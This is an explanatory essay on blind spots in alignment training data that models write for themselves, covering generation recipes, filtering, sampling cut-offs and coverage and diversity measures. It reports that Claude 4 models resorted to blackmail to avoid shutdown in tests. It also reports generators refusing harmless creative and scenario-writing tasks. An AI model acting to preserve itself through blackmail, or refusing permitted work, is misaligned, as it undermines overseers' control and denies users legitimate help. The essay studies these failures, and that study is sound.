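# Coverage gaps in alignment training data that a model generates for itself

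## Why models now write their own alignment training

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from learning to predict text. How they use those abilities depends on a later and much smaller round of training. Alignment training is the part of that round meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, such as by telling the truth or refusing to help with a burglary. It is separate from training for skills such as mathematics. Every example used in alignment training needs a situation in which the model has to act. People used to write most of these situations. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used language models to write them, and sometimes the model that writes the situations, or its immediate successor, is then trained on them.

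When a model invents the situations used to teach it a set of principles, the training applies those principles only to situations the model happens to invent. Any kind of situation that it never writes, or writes far too rarely for its importance, is a blind spot in the training. If the model also writes the tests, they have the same blind spots.

Suppose a married couple share one account with an AI assistant. The husband asks it to help plan a surprise party for his wife on Saturday and to keep the party secret. The next day, the wife asks whether anything is happening on Saturday. The developer wants the model to be honest with everyone and to respect reasonable confidences, and most people would find a way to do both ("you might ask him about that"). A model could instead give the party away, or lie and say that Saturday is free. The lie would do little harm here, but it would do a good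 deal if the husband had asked for discretion about an emptied savings account. If the model was trained on thousands of conversations about honesty, covering things like flattering verdicts on bad novels and invented job references, but always with a single user, it has had no practice at being honest when two people share an account.

The model may well handle the couple properly anyway, because what it learned from the novels and the references carries over, and developers count on that. But nobody has checked, because neither the training nor the tests include such a conversation.

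### Scenario, response and judgement

An assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given the wife's question, a base model may produce an answer, her next message, or the opening of a short story about a marriage. Post-training turns it into an assistant in two ways. In training by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), the developer supplies conversations with good replies and adjusts the model to make similar replies more probable. In training by reward (reinforcement learning), the model writes replies, a person or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour replies like those that scored well. The scorer is often a preference model, a separate network that has learned from many comparisons which of two replies is better. Some developers put the standard in writing as a constitution, sometimes called a model specification, which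 sets out how the model should act and why.

Both routes draw on scenarios, responses and judgements, and a model can supply any of them. A scenario consists of the user's message, any system instructions from the business that runs the service, and any tools, such as access to the couple's calendar. A response is what the assistant does in that scenario. A judgement is a decision that one response is better than another. The model that writes the scenarios is called the generator, even if a different model is being trained.

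A scenario that no one wrote leaves nothing to review, unlike a poor reply or a bad judgement. If a model writes a poor reply to the wife, a reviewer can find it in the data and a second model can rewrite it. If a model judges badly, people can judge the same pair of replies and compare their judgements with the model's. Improving the replies or the judge does not add the missing scenario, because both work only with scenarios that already exist.

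The usual safeguard is a held-out test whose scenarios differ from those in training, so that a model can pass only by generalizing. For a model trained on the surprise party, a surprise retirement dinner would be too similar. A better test would involve two business partners who share an assistant while one of them quietly negotiates to leave the firm. But someone has to think of that scenario, and if the generator that wrote the training data also writes the test, the test may well omit the same kinds of situations.

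### From seed tasks to a constitution

Researchers first turned to model-written data because relying on people to write examples limited the supply. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) aimed to teach GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, to follow instructions. They argued that writing examples by hand takes creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, and that human-written examples tend to cluster around tasks already popular in language research. The early concern about narrow coverage (the share of real situations that the training represents) was therefore about human-written data.

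Their remedy began with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote. At each step, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions, six from the seeds and two from the model's own earlier output, and prompted it for more. The program discarded any new instruction worded too much like an existing one and added the rest to the pool, which grew to 52,445 instructions. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the data it had generated. On a standard set of unseen tasks, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, about a point below InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on private user data and human annotations. The generated data contained many errors. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% of the examples were right in every part. For a second test, of everyday uses such as email and programming, some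 of the researchers wrote 252 new instructions by hand, so people still supplied both the seeds and much of the evaluation.

Following instructions is closer to a skill than to a value, but in the same month *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) applied model-written data to harmful requests. The method, developed at Anthropic, has an imitation stage and a reward stage. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out something harmful, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticizes its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrites the answer. It does this four times per request, and a base model is then trained to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the resulting model writes two replies to each request, another model picks the one that better fits a principle, and a preference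 model trained partly on those picks supplies the reward.

The paper's abstract describes the list of principles as the only human oversight. That holds for the labels that mark answers as harmful, but people contributed a good deal more to the data as a whole, as the counts from Bai and colleagues show:

| Ingredient | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | All (16 for each stage) | None |
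| Harmful requests, imitation stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Further harmful requests, reward stage | None | 491,142 |
| Helpfulness requests, imitation stage | 135,296 | None |
| Further helpfulness requests, reward stage | None | 474,300 |
| Criticisms and rewritten answers | A few worked examples | All the rest |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | None | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | None |

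*Constitutional AI* is best known for replacing human judgements with a model's, but it also used a model to write most of the requests. Crowdworkers wrote some of the harmful requests while trying to bait a model into saying something objectionable, and a base model generated the rest by continuing the pattern from a few examples. By the reward stage, people had written about 6% of the harmful requests and 22% of the helpfulness ones.

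Bai and colleagues tested the judgements by giving models of several sizes 438 pairs of replies that researchers had written and ranked. The larger models came close to preference models trained on human feedback. This check was possible because there were pairs to judge. They automated the judging so that a developer could change the objective without collecting new human labels, and because human supervision may not keep up with models that match or exceed people at some tasks. They also warned that the approach further automates decisions and may well obscure them.

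Researchers soon began trying to widen the range of scenarios. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) added a step to Self-Instruct intended to improve the "diversity and coverage" of adversarial instructions, which are designed to make a model fail. The method compiles a list of topics, removes duplicates, and prompts the base model to write instructions of a given type on each topic.

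By 2026 the constitution had grown from a short list into a long essay. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have in more than eighty pages, and gives reasons throughout. People wrote most of it, with Amanda Askell as the main author, but several Claude models commented on drafts and supplied some first-draft text. When Anthropic announced the document in January, it said that Claude uses it to construct training data: material that teaches the constitution, conversations to which the constitution might be relevant, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The last three are the scenario, the response and the judgement, and all can be used to train later Claude models.

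Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules partly because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". A set of training scenarios has the same problem, since a person or a model has to think of each case. They argue that a model that understands the reasons behind a principle can apply it to cases nobody listed. If they are right, gaps in the set matter less.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an account of recent alignment training at Anthropic, shows how much of the writing the model now does. For one dataset, the researchers gave Claude the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worried them, and Claude wrote the list of relevant principles, the types of prompt, the scenarios, the prompts and the replies. The researchers' contribution also included notes on style, such as a complaint that the simulated users kept introducing themselves by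 name. They write that they "obviously can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario."

Their results are also strong evidence that the quality of the replies matters, not just the scenarios. When they skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrites each reply to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour on their tests rose from about 1% to 19%. Skipping the step that polishes the prompts raised it only to 2%, within the margin of error. This comparison is weaker evidence about coverage, because polishing a prompt barely changes the range of situations.

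People may soon do even less of this work. After an experiment in which AI agents proposed training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that automated alignment post-training "could become practical in the near term". It had not tested whether the gains from these fixes would last through extensive further reinforcement learning.

### Three meanings of "cannot imagine"

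The claim that a generator "cannot imagine" the couple with the shared login could refer to any of three different problems, and a fix for one may do nothing for another.

Taken strictly, it means that the scenario has no chance of appearing. A language model writes by drawing each word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. It ordinarily gives every candidate some probability, so the model alone seldom produces a true zero. The program around the model can easily create one. Wang and colleagues discarded instructions containing words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because GPT-3 could not handle images. If the husband had asked for captions for the party pictures, the filter would have removed his request every time GPT-3 wrote it, so a larger sample would not have helped.

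More often, the generator can produce the scenario but rarely does. Suppose that, when prompted for conversations that test honesty, it produces one with two people behind the same login once in 100,000 attempts. A developer who generates 10,000 conversations then has less than a 10% chance of getting even one. Wang and colleagues expected this kind of problem, noting that language models gain most on common uses of language and may gain very little on rare ones, so a model trained on its own instructions might be brittle when a request is uncommon or creative. A larger sample does help in this case, but the rarer the scenario, the more conversations the developer has to generate.

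The remaining possibility is that the generator could write the scenario well, but no prompt asks for it. If a current model is prompted for a conversation in which two people share an assistant and one of them is hiding something, a surprise party is likely to be among the first things it produces. Models have read about nearly everything, so they are unlikely to lack a scenario entirely, but this is weak reassurance about blind spots because it doesn't help when the request leaves the scenario out. The recipe that Kutasov and colleagues used called for users with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, which doesn't describe a wife asking about Saturday when a surprise party is planned. The sample conversation they print, chosen at random, has the cybersecurity architect of a power grid asking how much of the network an automated defence should be free to disrupt without human approval.

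Kutasov and colleagues also report a much larger omission of this kind. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, nearly all the training environments meant to make them harmless were chats with a user, without tools. In tests that put Claude 4 in charge of a fictional company's e-mail, it sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down, which the researchers now attribute largely to that gap. Whoever wrote the chats, a model could write the missing kind of scenario. Claude produced tens of thousands when the researchers asked for situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, but they asked only after the tests had revealed the blackmail.

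## How a model writes scenarios, and where situations drop out

Kutasov and colleagues published two recipes for model-written training data. One produces "difficult advice", a dataset of conversations in which a user wants advice on an ethical problem. The other produces texts about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, for synthetic document training, in which a model learns from ordinary-looking documents instead of conversations. In both, Claude starts with something broad and divides it into narrower pieces until each is small enough to write up. At each step it can divide only what the previous step produced, so if it omits something early, everything that would have come from it is missing too. In later steps, refusals and filters remove scenarios that Claude did think of.

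The couple with the shared account could drop out at almost any of these steps, for a different reason each time.

### The worry that starts it

The advice recipe begins with the researchers giving Claude a worry, prompted by the blackmail tests, that a model is "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". Every principle Claude lists must be relevant to that worry and grounded in the constitution.

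The couple's situation probably drops out here. The constitution bears directly on the wife's question, since it rules out even white lies. But Claude has no interests at stake in a surprise party, so the list is unlikely to include a principle about keeping one person's confidence while being honest with another. In a shorter summary of the same recipe, Kutasov and colleagues first split the constitution into sections for different prompts to address. That would spread the scenarios more evenly if every section got its share.

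A second team's experience suggests that the opening sentence matters a great deal. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, used the advice recipe to train small add-ons for open models, which a company can apply at whatever strength it chooses. They reused the worry about extreme action almost word for word, and they note that the resulting principles concentrate on oversight, honesty and self-interest. The sentence enters the process only once, when Claude Opus 5 lists the principles, but every later step works from that list. Lowet and Kurzeja also wanted to stop people from misusing models, which the sentence doesn't mention. (The add-ons helped with that anyway, which is a point in favour of generalization.)

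Developers can start from traits they want the model to have, instead of from a failure. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a version of the recipe for Gemini 3 Flash that starts from a short list of such traits. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and twelve domains, such as health, law and education. A model then wrote conversations that paired a trait with a domain. In one, a user has fifty minutes before a VIP tour and wants brighter status lights on 620 working robots, which would require updating their firmware. A developer who started from a worry about blackmail would be unlikely to arrive at that scenario.

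A grid like this keeps the generator from writing about truthfulness only in the settings it defaults to, but it guarantees coverage only of the listed traits and domains. The couple could still appear under truthfulness, and this is more likely because Jagadeesh and colleagues steered the generator towards conflicting interests. But no trait or domain on the lists requires a scenario where two people use the same assistant and want different things from it.

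### From a principle to a message

Suppose the researchers named a broader worry, that a model may deceive one person to please another, and Claude listed the principle that a model should keep a secret without lying to protect it. Claude next proposes types of prompt for each principle, a step that Kutasov and colleagues left very open-ended so that Claude could explore broadly. For each combination of principle and type, Claude then invents a scenario that it thinks will test a model's belief in the principle, and writes the system instructions and the user's message.

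Lowet and Kurzeja's version had 40 principles, ten types for each principle and ten situations for each type, or 4,000 scenarios in all. Leaving out a situation therefore removes one scenario, leaving out a type removes ten, and leaving out a principle removes a hundred. The largest omissions are also the easiest to check for, since a person can read a list of 40 principles in a few minutes, though they would still need to notice what was missing.

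They also built a second dataset, about careful work with no ethical content, to separate the effect of the values from the effect of training on model-written text in general. They assigned each scenario in it a domain from a menu of 43, including cooking, astronomy, gardening and home repair. They list this menu as one of the differences between the two datasets. The ethical dataset had no reserved place for a domain such as family life.

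The form of the conversation excludes situations too. In the difficult advice data, the user has the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues chose this form so that the training data would look nothing like their tests, in which the AI itself has the dilemma. Such a dataset could include the husband asking whether he should tell his wife about the savings account, but not the wife's question about Saturday, because she isn't asking for advice and doesn't know there is a dilemma. The recipe also produces one set of system instructions and one user message, which leaves no natural place for a second person who wrote the day before. Claude would have to put the husband's request into the system instructions, perhaps as a note saved from an earlier conversation.

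Google DeepMind's team had a broader version of this problem. Each of their conversations had one user message, usually a request for difficult advice. They write that if every prompt is an occasion to show a desirable trait, many kinds of request "just won't be covered". For instance, their data contained no tool calls, and training sometimes made the model worse at using tools. Mixing in ordinary chat data from the model's earlier training helped a lot. That restores everyday requests, but it adds a hard case like the couple's only if the ordinary data happened to include one.

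### Editing the prompts

Claude next drafts a reply, looks at the scenario, prompt and reply together, and rewrites the prompt. The researchers' instructions for this step show what Claude tends to write without guidance. Many of the system instructions began with "You are". The users it wrote opened with "Hi there", explained far more background than a person would, and sent long, well-organized messages. In the document recipe, the researchers banned seven names: Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily.

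Removing one repeated pattern can introduce another. Lowet and Kurzeja relayed the advice to vary the openings, then found that 33.6% of the system instructions in their ethical dataset started with the label "Deployment context:", which a phrase in their own template had prompted. In the dataset without ethical content, 60% of the openings began with "This assistant". The rewriting in *Teaching Claude Why* also seems only partly successful, judging by the sample conversation about the power grid. The architect's message still runs to four orderly paragraphs and includes the date of an earlier accident and the number of customers who lost power.

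People noticed these habits because they are visible in the text, and a name is easy to ban, but a repeated plot is harder to spot. Google DeepMind's team once tried to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification, using examples that each looked reasonable. The model learned to always ask for clarification, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

Changing the names and wording in a scenario also does little to change the situation. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gave an automated tester a second model that wrote more lifelike user messages. The tester was checking whether a target model flatters its users, and a judge model compared each test with a real conversation and tried to identify the fake. With this second model, the opening message fooled the judge 47% of the time, up from 23%. Whole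 conversations became no more convincing, because the judge identified them mainly by their harmful subject matter and tidy plots.

The wife's message, "Anything on this Saturday?", fits the editing instructions in one respect, because it is short, has no background, and sounds like a person. But other parts of the instructions could ruin the scenario. The researchers complain that system instructions often claim the model has information it plainly doesn't have, so they tell Claude either to spell out how the model would get the information or to paste it into the user's message. Pasting the husband's request into his wife's message would give away the party. The researchers also praise the existing messages for putting the model in a difficult position and for containing enough information to make the situation clear. The wife's message does neither by itself, so Claude could easily try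 to improve it by expanding it into three paragraphs about her suspicions.

Kutasov and colleagues also tell Claude that when the model refuses to play along with a draft scenario, the scenario is generally "too extreme or unrealistic", and that Claude should make it more believable or say outright that it is role-play. This advice makes sense for their example, a prompt telling the model that it is the president of the United States. But a model may also refuse because it has misjudged a situation that real people bring to it, and toning down that scenario removes the practice the model most needs.

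### Refusals and minimum scores

Sometimes the generator refuses to write a prompt. Claude Opus 5 refused to draft about 10% of the prompts for Lowet and Kurzeja's ethical advice data, compared with 3% for the data about careful work. The refusals in the ethical set are unlikely to be spread evenly, since a principle about weapons will probably cause more of them than one about admitting mistakes. An even spread would remove about ten of each principle's hundred scenarios, but roughly 400 refusals are enough to remove every scenario for four principles.

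When Opus 5 refused to write a story, such as one about a "utilitarian calculus for a pathogen", Lowet and Kurzeja had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, write it. This is an easy fix, but someone has to keep track of the refusals.

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests how well AI tools design interactive stories, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused four harmless creative tasks as "violative cyber content", even on repeated attempts. An OpenAI image model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Some refusals went away on a second try, and others only when the testers added that the content was fictional. The benchmark attributes the refusals to safety filters that the companies added. A developer generating data in-house may be able to switch such filters off, so these refusals probably affect outside researchers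 more.

Finished conversations then go through scoring. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Opus 5 rates each one from 0 to 10, and Lowet and Kurzeja discard everything below a minimum that they set after reading a pilot sample by hand. Together with the refusals and several other filters, this removed about half of the ethical advice:

| Dataset (Lowet and Kurzeja) | Planned | Kept | Share kept | Minimum scores |
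|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical advice | 4,000 | 1,960 | 49% | 9 for alignment, 8 for realism |
| Advice on careful work | 3,000 | 1,995 | 67% | 8 on every scale |
| Ethical stories | 18,000 | 16,321 | 91% | 8 for consistency, 8 for quality |
| Stories of careful work | 18,000 | 16,294 | 91% | 8 on every scale |

Some of these losses have nothing to do with ethics. Lowet and Kurzeja removed batches of 760, 1,297 and 338 records to get rid of stock phrases such as "Deployment context:", so a good scenario could be dropped because of how its system instructions began.

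The alignment score is more troubling, because a low score for the reply removes the scenario too. A conversation is kept only if Opus 5 writes a reply that another copy of Opus 5 rates at least 9, which is easiest when the right answer is clear. When two values conflict, a careful scorer might well give every possible reply a 7, and those are the situations in which a model most needs practice. The wife's case could also be lost because Lowet and Kurzeja discard replies that the scorer marks as refusals. "You might ask him about that" is a good reply partly because it declines to answer, so the scorer could mark it as a refusal.

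*Safety for Whom?* (2026) formally describes the same kind of loss in training a model to refuse harmful requests. The model gets one attempt at each request in the harmful set H, with instructions that steer it towards refusing, and a second model checks the result. If f⁻¹(Ref) is the set of requests for which this produced an accepted refusal, the "drop set" D = H \ f⁻¹(Ref) contains the harmful requests for which it did not. The training data therefore loses the requests that the model failed to refuse even when steered to. One of the paper's remedies is to keep such a request and attach an all-purpose refusal borrowed from another.

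A realism score carries a different risk, which is that the judge may mark down realistic scenarios because they involve harm. The study of automated testing checked its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 25 real conversations in which users were in odd or vulnerable situations. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it often cited the harmful subject matter but rarely a tidy plot, so a tidy plot, unlike harm, is a fair sign of a fake. The judge was choosing between two conversations rather than scoring them out of ten, and the tests covered only flattery. Still, a minimum realism score of 8 could easily remove realistic emergencies more often than realistic questions about copyright. In the couple's case, it would then be more likely to remove the version with the emptied savings account than the one with the party.

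Duplicate removal is a greater risk to the party version. Google DeepMind's team, which also filters for realism, converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and drops prompts whose numbers are too close together. If the comparison covers only the user's message, a wife's question about Saturday looks like any other request to check a calendar, because the husband's request, which makes her case different, isn't in her message.

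### The document recipe

The document recipe gets its variety mainly from format. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, then splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Claude writes several documents for each subtype together, which makes them more likely to differ from one another. A fresh copy of Claude then reviews and rewrites each document, and a final round of scoring removes those that don't fit the constitution.

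If the model omits a top-level type, dozens of subtypes go missing with it, but the gap is more in kinds of text, such as the advice column, than in kinds of situation. Claude chooses the situations when it drafts the documents. The drafting prompt contains the subtype and the entire constitution, and a later prompt calls for each document to deal with only a small part of it. Neither prompt specifies which part, so Claude could write ten thousand documents in a hundred formats and keep returning to the same few passages.

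In some ways the couple is more likely to appear here. A story or forum thread can include any number of people, and the researchers' general instructions welcome documents that are only loosely related to the constitution. An advice column headed "Our assistant knew about my party" would fit, but Claude still has to come up with it, and nothing in the method suggests it. In an earlier experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had a base model write stories about AI that follows the constitution. The prompt described them as stories about superintelligent AI, which makes a household calendar an unlikely setting.

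The researchers deliberately rule out some versions of the couple's story. They require every quotation of Claude to agree fully with the constitution, because they don't want Claude to learn from examples of itself behaving badly. This sensible precaution means that no document can quote Claude telling the wife that Saturday is free and then show what happens when she finds out. If Claude wrote one anyway, the reviewing copy would have instructions to correct it, and the scoring step would remove it if the correction failed.

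Even a document on the right principle may contain no situation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested how much this matters, using an invented charter of rules for how an AI clerk should assign crews to shipping runs. Some documents worked through a particular assignment, with named crews and their records, while others only described the rules. The researchers trained the model Gemma 3 12B on documents about the charter, and then on practice assignments where following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 65% of the time if its documents had included worked cases, and 37% if they had only described the rules. Without any charter documents, the figure was 22%. An essay on why an assistant should be honest with everyone who uses it would probably help in the wife's case, but less than a story in which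 she asks about Saturday.

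## What coverage means and how far it can be measured

Coverage compares two distributions over kinds of conversation. Every possible conversation belongs to one kind, such as "a user wants a verdict on a novel" or "two people share an account and one of them has asked for secrecy". Here q(k) is the probability that the generator's next scenario is of kind k, and p(k) is the share of real conversations that are of kind k once people are using the model. A developer can sample from q as often as the budget allows. Nobody can sample from p before release, and p keeps changing afterwards as people find new uses for the model.

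The coverage of a training set is the sum of p(k) over every kind that appears in it at least once. Suppose 60% of the real conversations that test a model's honesty ask for a verdict on the user's work, 39% ask for help with an application, and 1% involve a shared account. Training data with only the first two kinds has 99% coverage. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do in the other 1%, so a developer might want to weight each kind by that harm.

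The figure also depends on how situations are sorted into categories. If the wife's message is classed as "a question about a calendar", any calendar scenario covers it. Useful categories separate situations in which the model should behave differently, but whoever chooses the categories must already have some idea of what those situations are.

### The chance that a kind is missing

Suppose the generator writes a certain kind of scenario with probability e. If it writes n scenarios independently, the chance that none of them is of that kind is (1 − e)^n, which is very close to exp(−ne) for small e.

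If e is 1 in 100,000, a set of 10,000 scenarios has no example of the kind about 90% of the time. That falls to about 37% for 100,000 scenarios and about 5% for 300,000. A 95% chance of getting at least one example takes about 3/e scenarios. A set of that size contains only three examples on average, which gives the model little practice.

Deployment is far larger than any of these training sets. A situation that comes up once in a million real conversations comes up about 1,000 times in a billion. Even if the generator matched real use perfectly, so that q and p were the same, a developer would need about three million scenarios for a 95% chance of including that situation at least once. Training sets would therefore have blind spots even with a perfect generator, though distortion makes them worse.

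The formula assumes independent draws, but in the advice recipe that Kutasov and colleagues published, every scenario comes from a single list of principles. Suppose that one such list in 100 includes a principle about keeping one user's confidence from another, and that only those lists produce scenarios involving a shared account, at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The average rate is still 1 in 100,000. But a developer who draws one list and expands it into 300,000 scenarios has a 99% chance of missing the shared account, compared with 5% if the draws were independent, and generating more scenarios from the same list would not lower that chance. Spreading the 300,000 scenarios over 300 separately drawn lists would reduce it to about 15%.

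### When a small probability becomes zero

A model's support is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. A language model usually gives every possible next word some probability, so its support includes every finite text that the rules of generation permit, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). Taken at face value, this means that a generator could produce any scenario.

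But the program that draws the words often changes the probabilities first. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 95%, and gives the rest a probability of zero. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the default in the conversational systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of the old model GPT-2, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". With a 95% threshold, "is" reaches the threshold by itself, so the program can never write "My name was". Another rule, min-p, keeps any word that is at least a set fraction as probable as the most probable word. If that fraction is a tenth, a word needs a probability of at least 0.096 here, and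 only "is" qualifies because all the other words share the remaining 0.04.

Developers have good reason to cut off the tail, because a model's smallest probabilities are often errors. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every word drawn could really occur in that context. They also note that any such threshold necessarily discards some words that could occur.

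Suppose a generator has written "This assistant serves", and the next word is "a" with probability 93%, "one" with 3% and "two" with 1%. If it samples only from the most likely words that together reach 95%, it keeps "a" and "one" and rules out "two". It can still describe an assistant that serves two people by writing "a married couple". A kind of situation disappears completely only if the cut-off blocks every way of writing it. But an unusual scenario tends to need several unlikely words in a row, and each has to fall within the 95%.

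Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities so that unlikely words come up more often, remedies this only up to a point. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote maths problems for another model to solve. At a temperature of 1.5 or more, it could not write enough valid problems to fill a single batch.

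In practice, it matters little whether a scenario's probability is zero or nearly zero. A scenario with a probability of one in a trillion is in the model's support but will not be in anyone's training data. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical study of models that search for new knowledge, uses the term "effective support" for what a generator produces with non-negligible probability on the available computing budget.

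### Estimating what the generator has yet to write

A developer can estimate how much of q a sample has missed without knowing which kinds are missing. This quantity, called the missing mass, is the sum of q(k) over every kind k that has not yet appeared. The standard estimate is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size.

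If a developer sorts 10,000 scenarios into kinds and finds 1,200 kinds that appear only once, the next scenario has about a 12% chance (1,200/10,000) of being of a new kind. This estimate works because, if one scenario is removed from the set at random, its kind is new to the remaining 9,999 exactly when it appeared only once, which is true of 1,200 of the 10,000.

The estimate works well for the total probability of unseen kinds but poorly for any rare kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound under which an estimate from 10,000 scenarios is within about five percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. If every kind in the sample appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero with the same margin of error, which is thousands of times larger than the probability of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios.

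A larger sample would fix that, but the estimate still would not measure coverage. The share of real use that the data leaves uncovered is the sum of p(k) over the unseen kinds, while the missing mass is the sum of q(k) over the same kinds. A generator might write thousands of scenarios about novels, thousands about job references, and nothing else. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is correct because the generator produces no other kinds. But if 5% of real conversations about honesty involve a second person, that 5% is uncovered even though the estimate is zero. Avestimehr and colleagues similarly describe Good–Turing as a diagnostic for repetition within one batch, not an estimate of how much valid knowledge remains undiscovered.

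An experiment on factual knowledge shows how large the difference can be. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models, most of them now several generations old, to name diseases, 50 at a time, in 3,000 separate requests. ChatGPT-4o named 589 different ones. Using a refined version of Good–Turing, the researchers estimated that it would reach 1,096 if it gave a hundred times as many answers. Even that total is under a tenth of the 11,872 diseases on the reference list they used to check the names. They could see this gap only by comparing the estimate with the list. Nobody has a complete list of the situations an assistant will meet, though researchers have drawn up partial ones by hand.

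The extrapolation calls for some caution. Li and colleagues tested it by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new items the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, far short of a hundred times.

### Measures of diversity

Since p is so hard to get at, researchers often measure how varied the generated data is and hope that variety goes with coverage. Five measures are common, and a set of four user messages is enough to show how each works:

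1. "Is my novel any good"
2. "Is my poem any good"
3. "Give me a frank verdict on this manuscript"
4. "Write a reference saying I managed ten people"

The first three put the model in the same position, since each user wants a verdict and may not like an honest one.

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording, and a higher score means more repetition. In a simple version, each message scores √(a × b), where a is the share of its words that also appear in another message and b is the share of its adjacent word pairs that do. The message about the novel shares four of its five words and two of its four pairs with the message about the poem, so both score √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. The other two messages share only the word "a" and no pairs, so they score zero. The average across the four messages is 0.32. Standard versions also count longer phrases.

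The other measures use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity s of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The mean embedding distance is the average of 1 − s over all pairs of texts. Suppose the first three messages have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the fourth. Three of the six pairs then have a distance of 0 and the other three a distance of 1, so the mean is 0.5.

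The Vendi score is an effective number of different items. Its calculation for K texts starts with a K-by-K table of their similarities. Dividing every entry by K gives a matrix with eigenvalues λ, and the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to K, when they are all unrelated (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). In the toy set, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the two groups, 3/4 and 1/4, which gives a score of 1.75.

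Dineen and colleagues define the novelty rate as the share of questions in a new batch whose nearest question from earlier batches is more than 0.3 away. If the previous batch had consisted of verdicts on novels, only the job reference would be new, so the rate would be 25%. Finally, a researcher can group texts that lie close together and count the members of each cluster, which here gives one cluster of three and one of one. Some developers also use such counts to reward a model that sets its own training tasks.

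| Measure | Toy value | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.32 | The same situation in new words, and different situations in the same words |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.5 | How many kinds there are: two tight, unrelated clusters can score the same as a hundred moderately different kinds |
| Vendi score | 1.75 | Rare kinds: one odd scenario among 999 identical ones raises the score only from 1 to 1.008 |
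| Novelty rate | 25% | Quality (gibberish is novel), and anything outside the generator's own history |
| Counts per cluster | 3 and 1 | Clusters with no members, and differences finer than the grouping |

Measures based on wording have missed losses of variety in practice. Karouzos and colleagues followed a family of models through post-training and found that the variety of wording held steady or rose while the variety of meaning fell. Dineen and colleagues report that standard measures of wording failed to detect that their problem-writing model had settled on a few templates.

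Measures based on meaning are better, but they too describe only the sample. Suppose the four messages were instead requests for a verdict on a novel, for a job reference, about a tax return and about a worrying test result. If their embeddings have zero similarity, the mean distance is 1, the Vendi score is 4, and there are four clusters. Those are the best possible scores for four messages, but the sample still lacks the shared account. A poor score is more informative. A Vendi score of 2 for 10,000 scenarios would be strong evidence of large gaps, because no plausible p is that narrow.

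### What theory says about learning from one's own samples

A model that trains on its own output can learn only from what it produces, and several groups have worked out how strict that limit is. Most of their results take the prompts as given and describe what happens when the model rarely produces the best reply to one.

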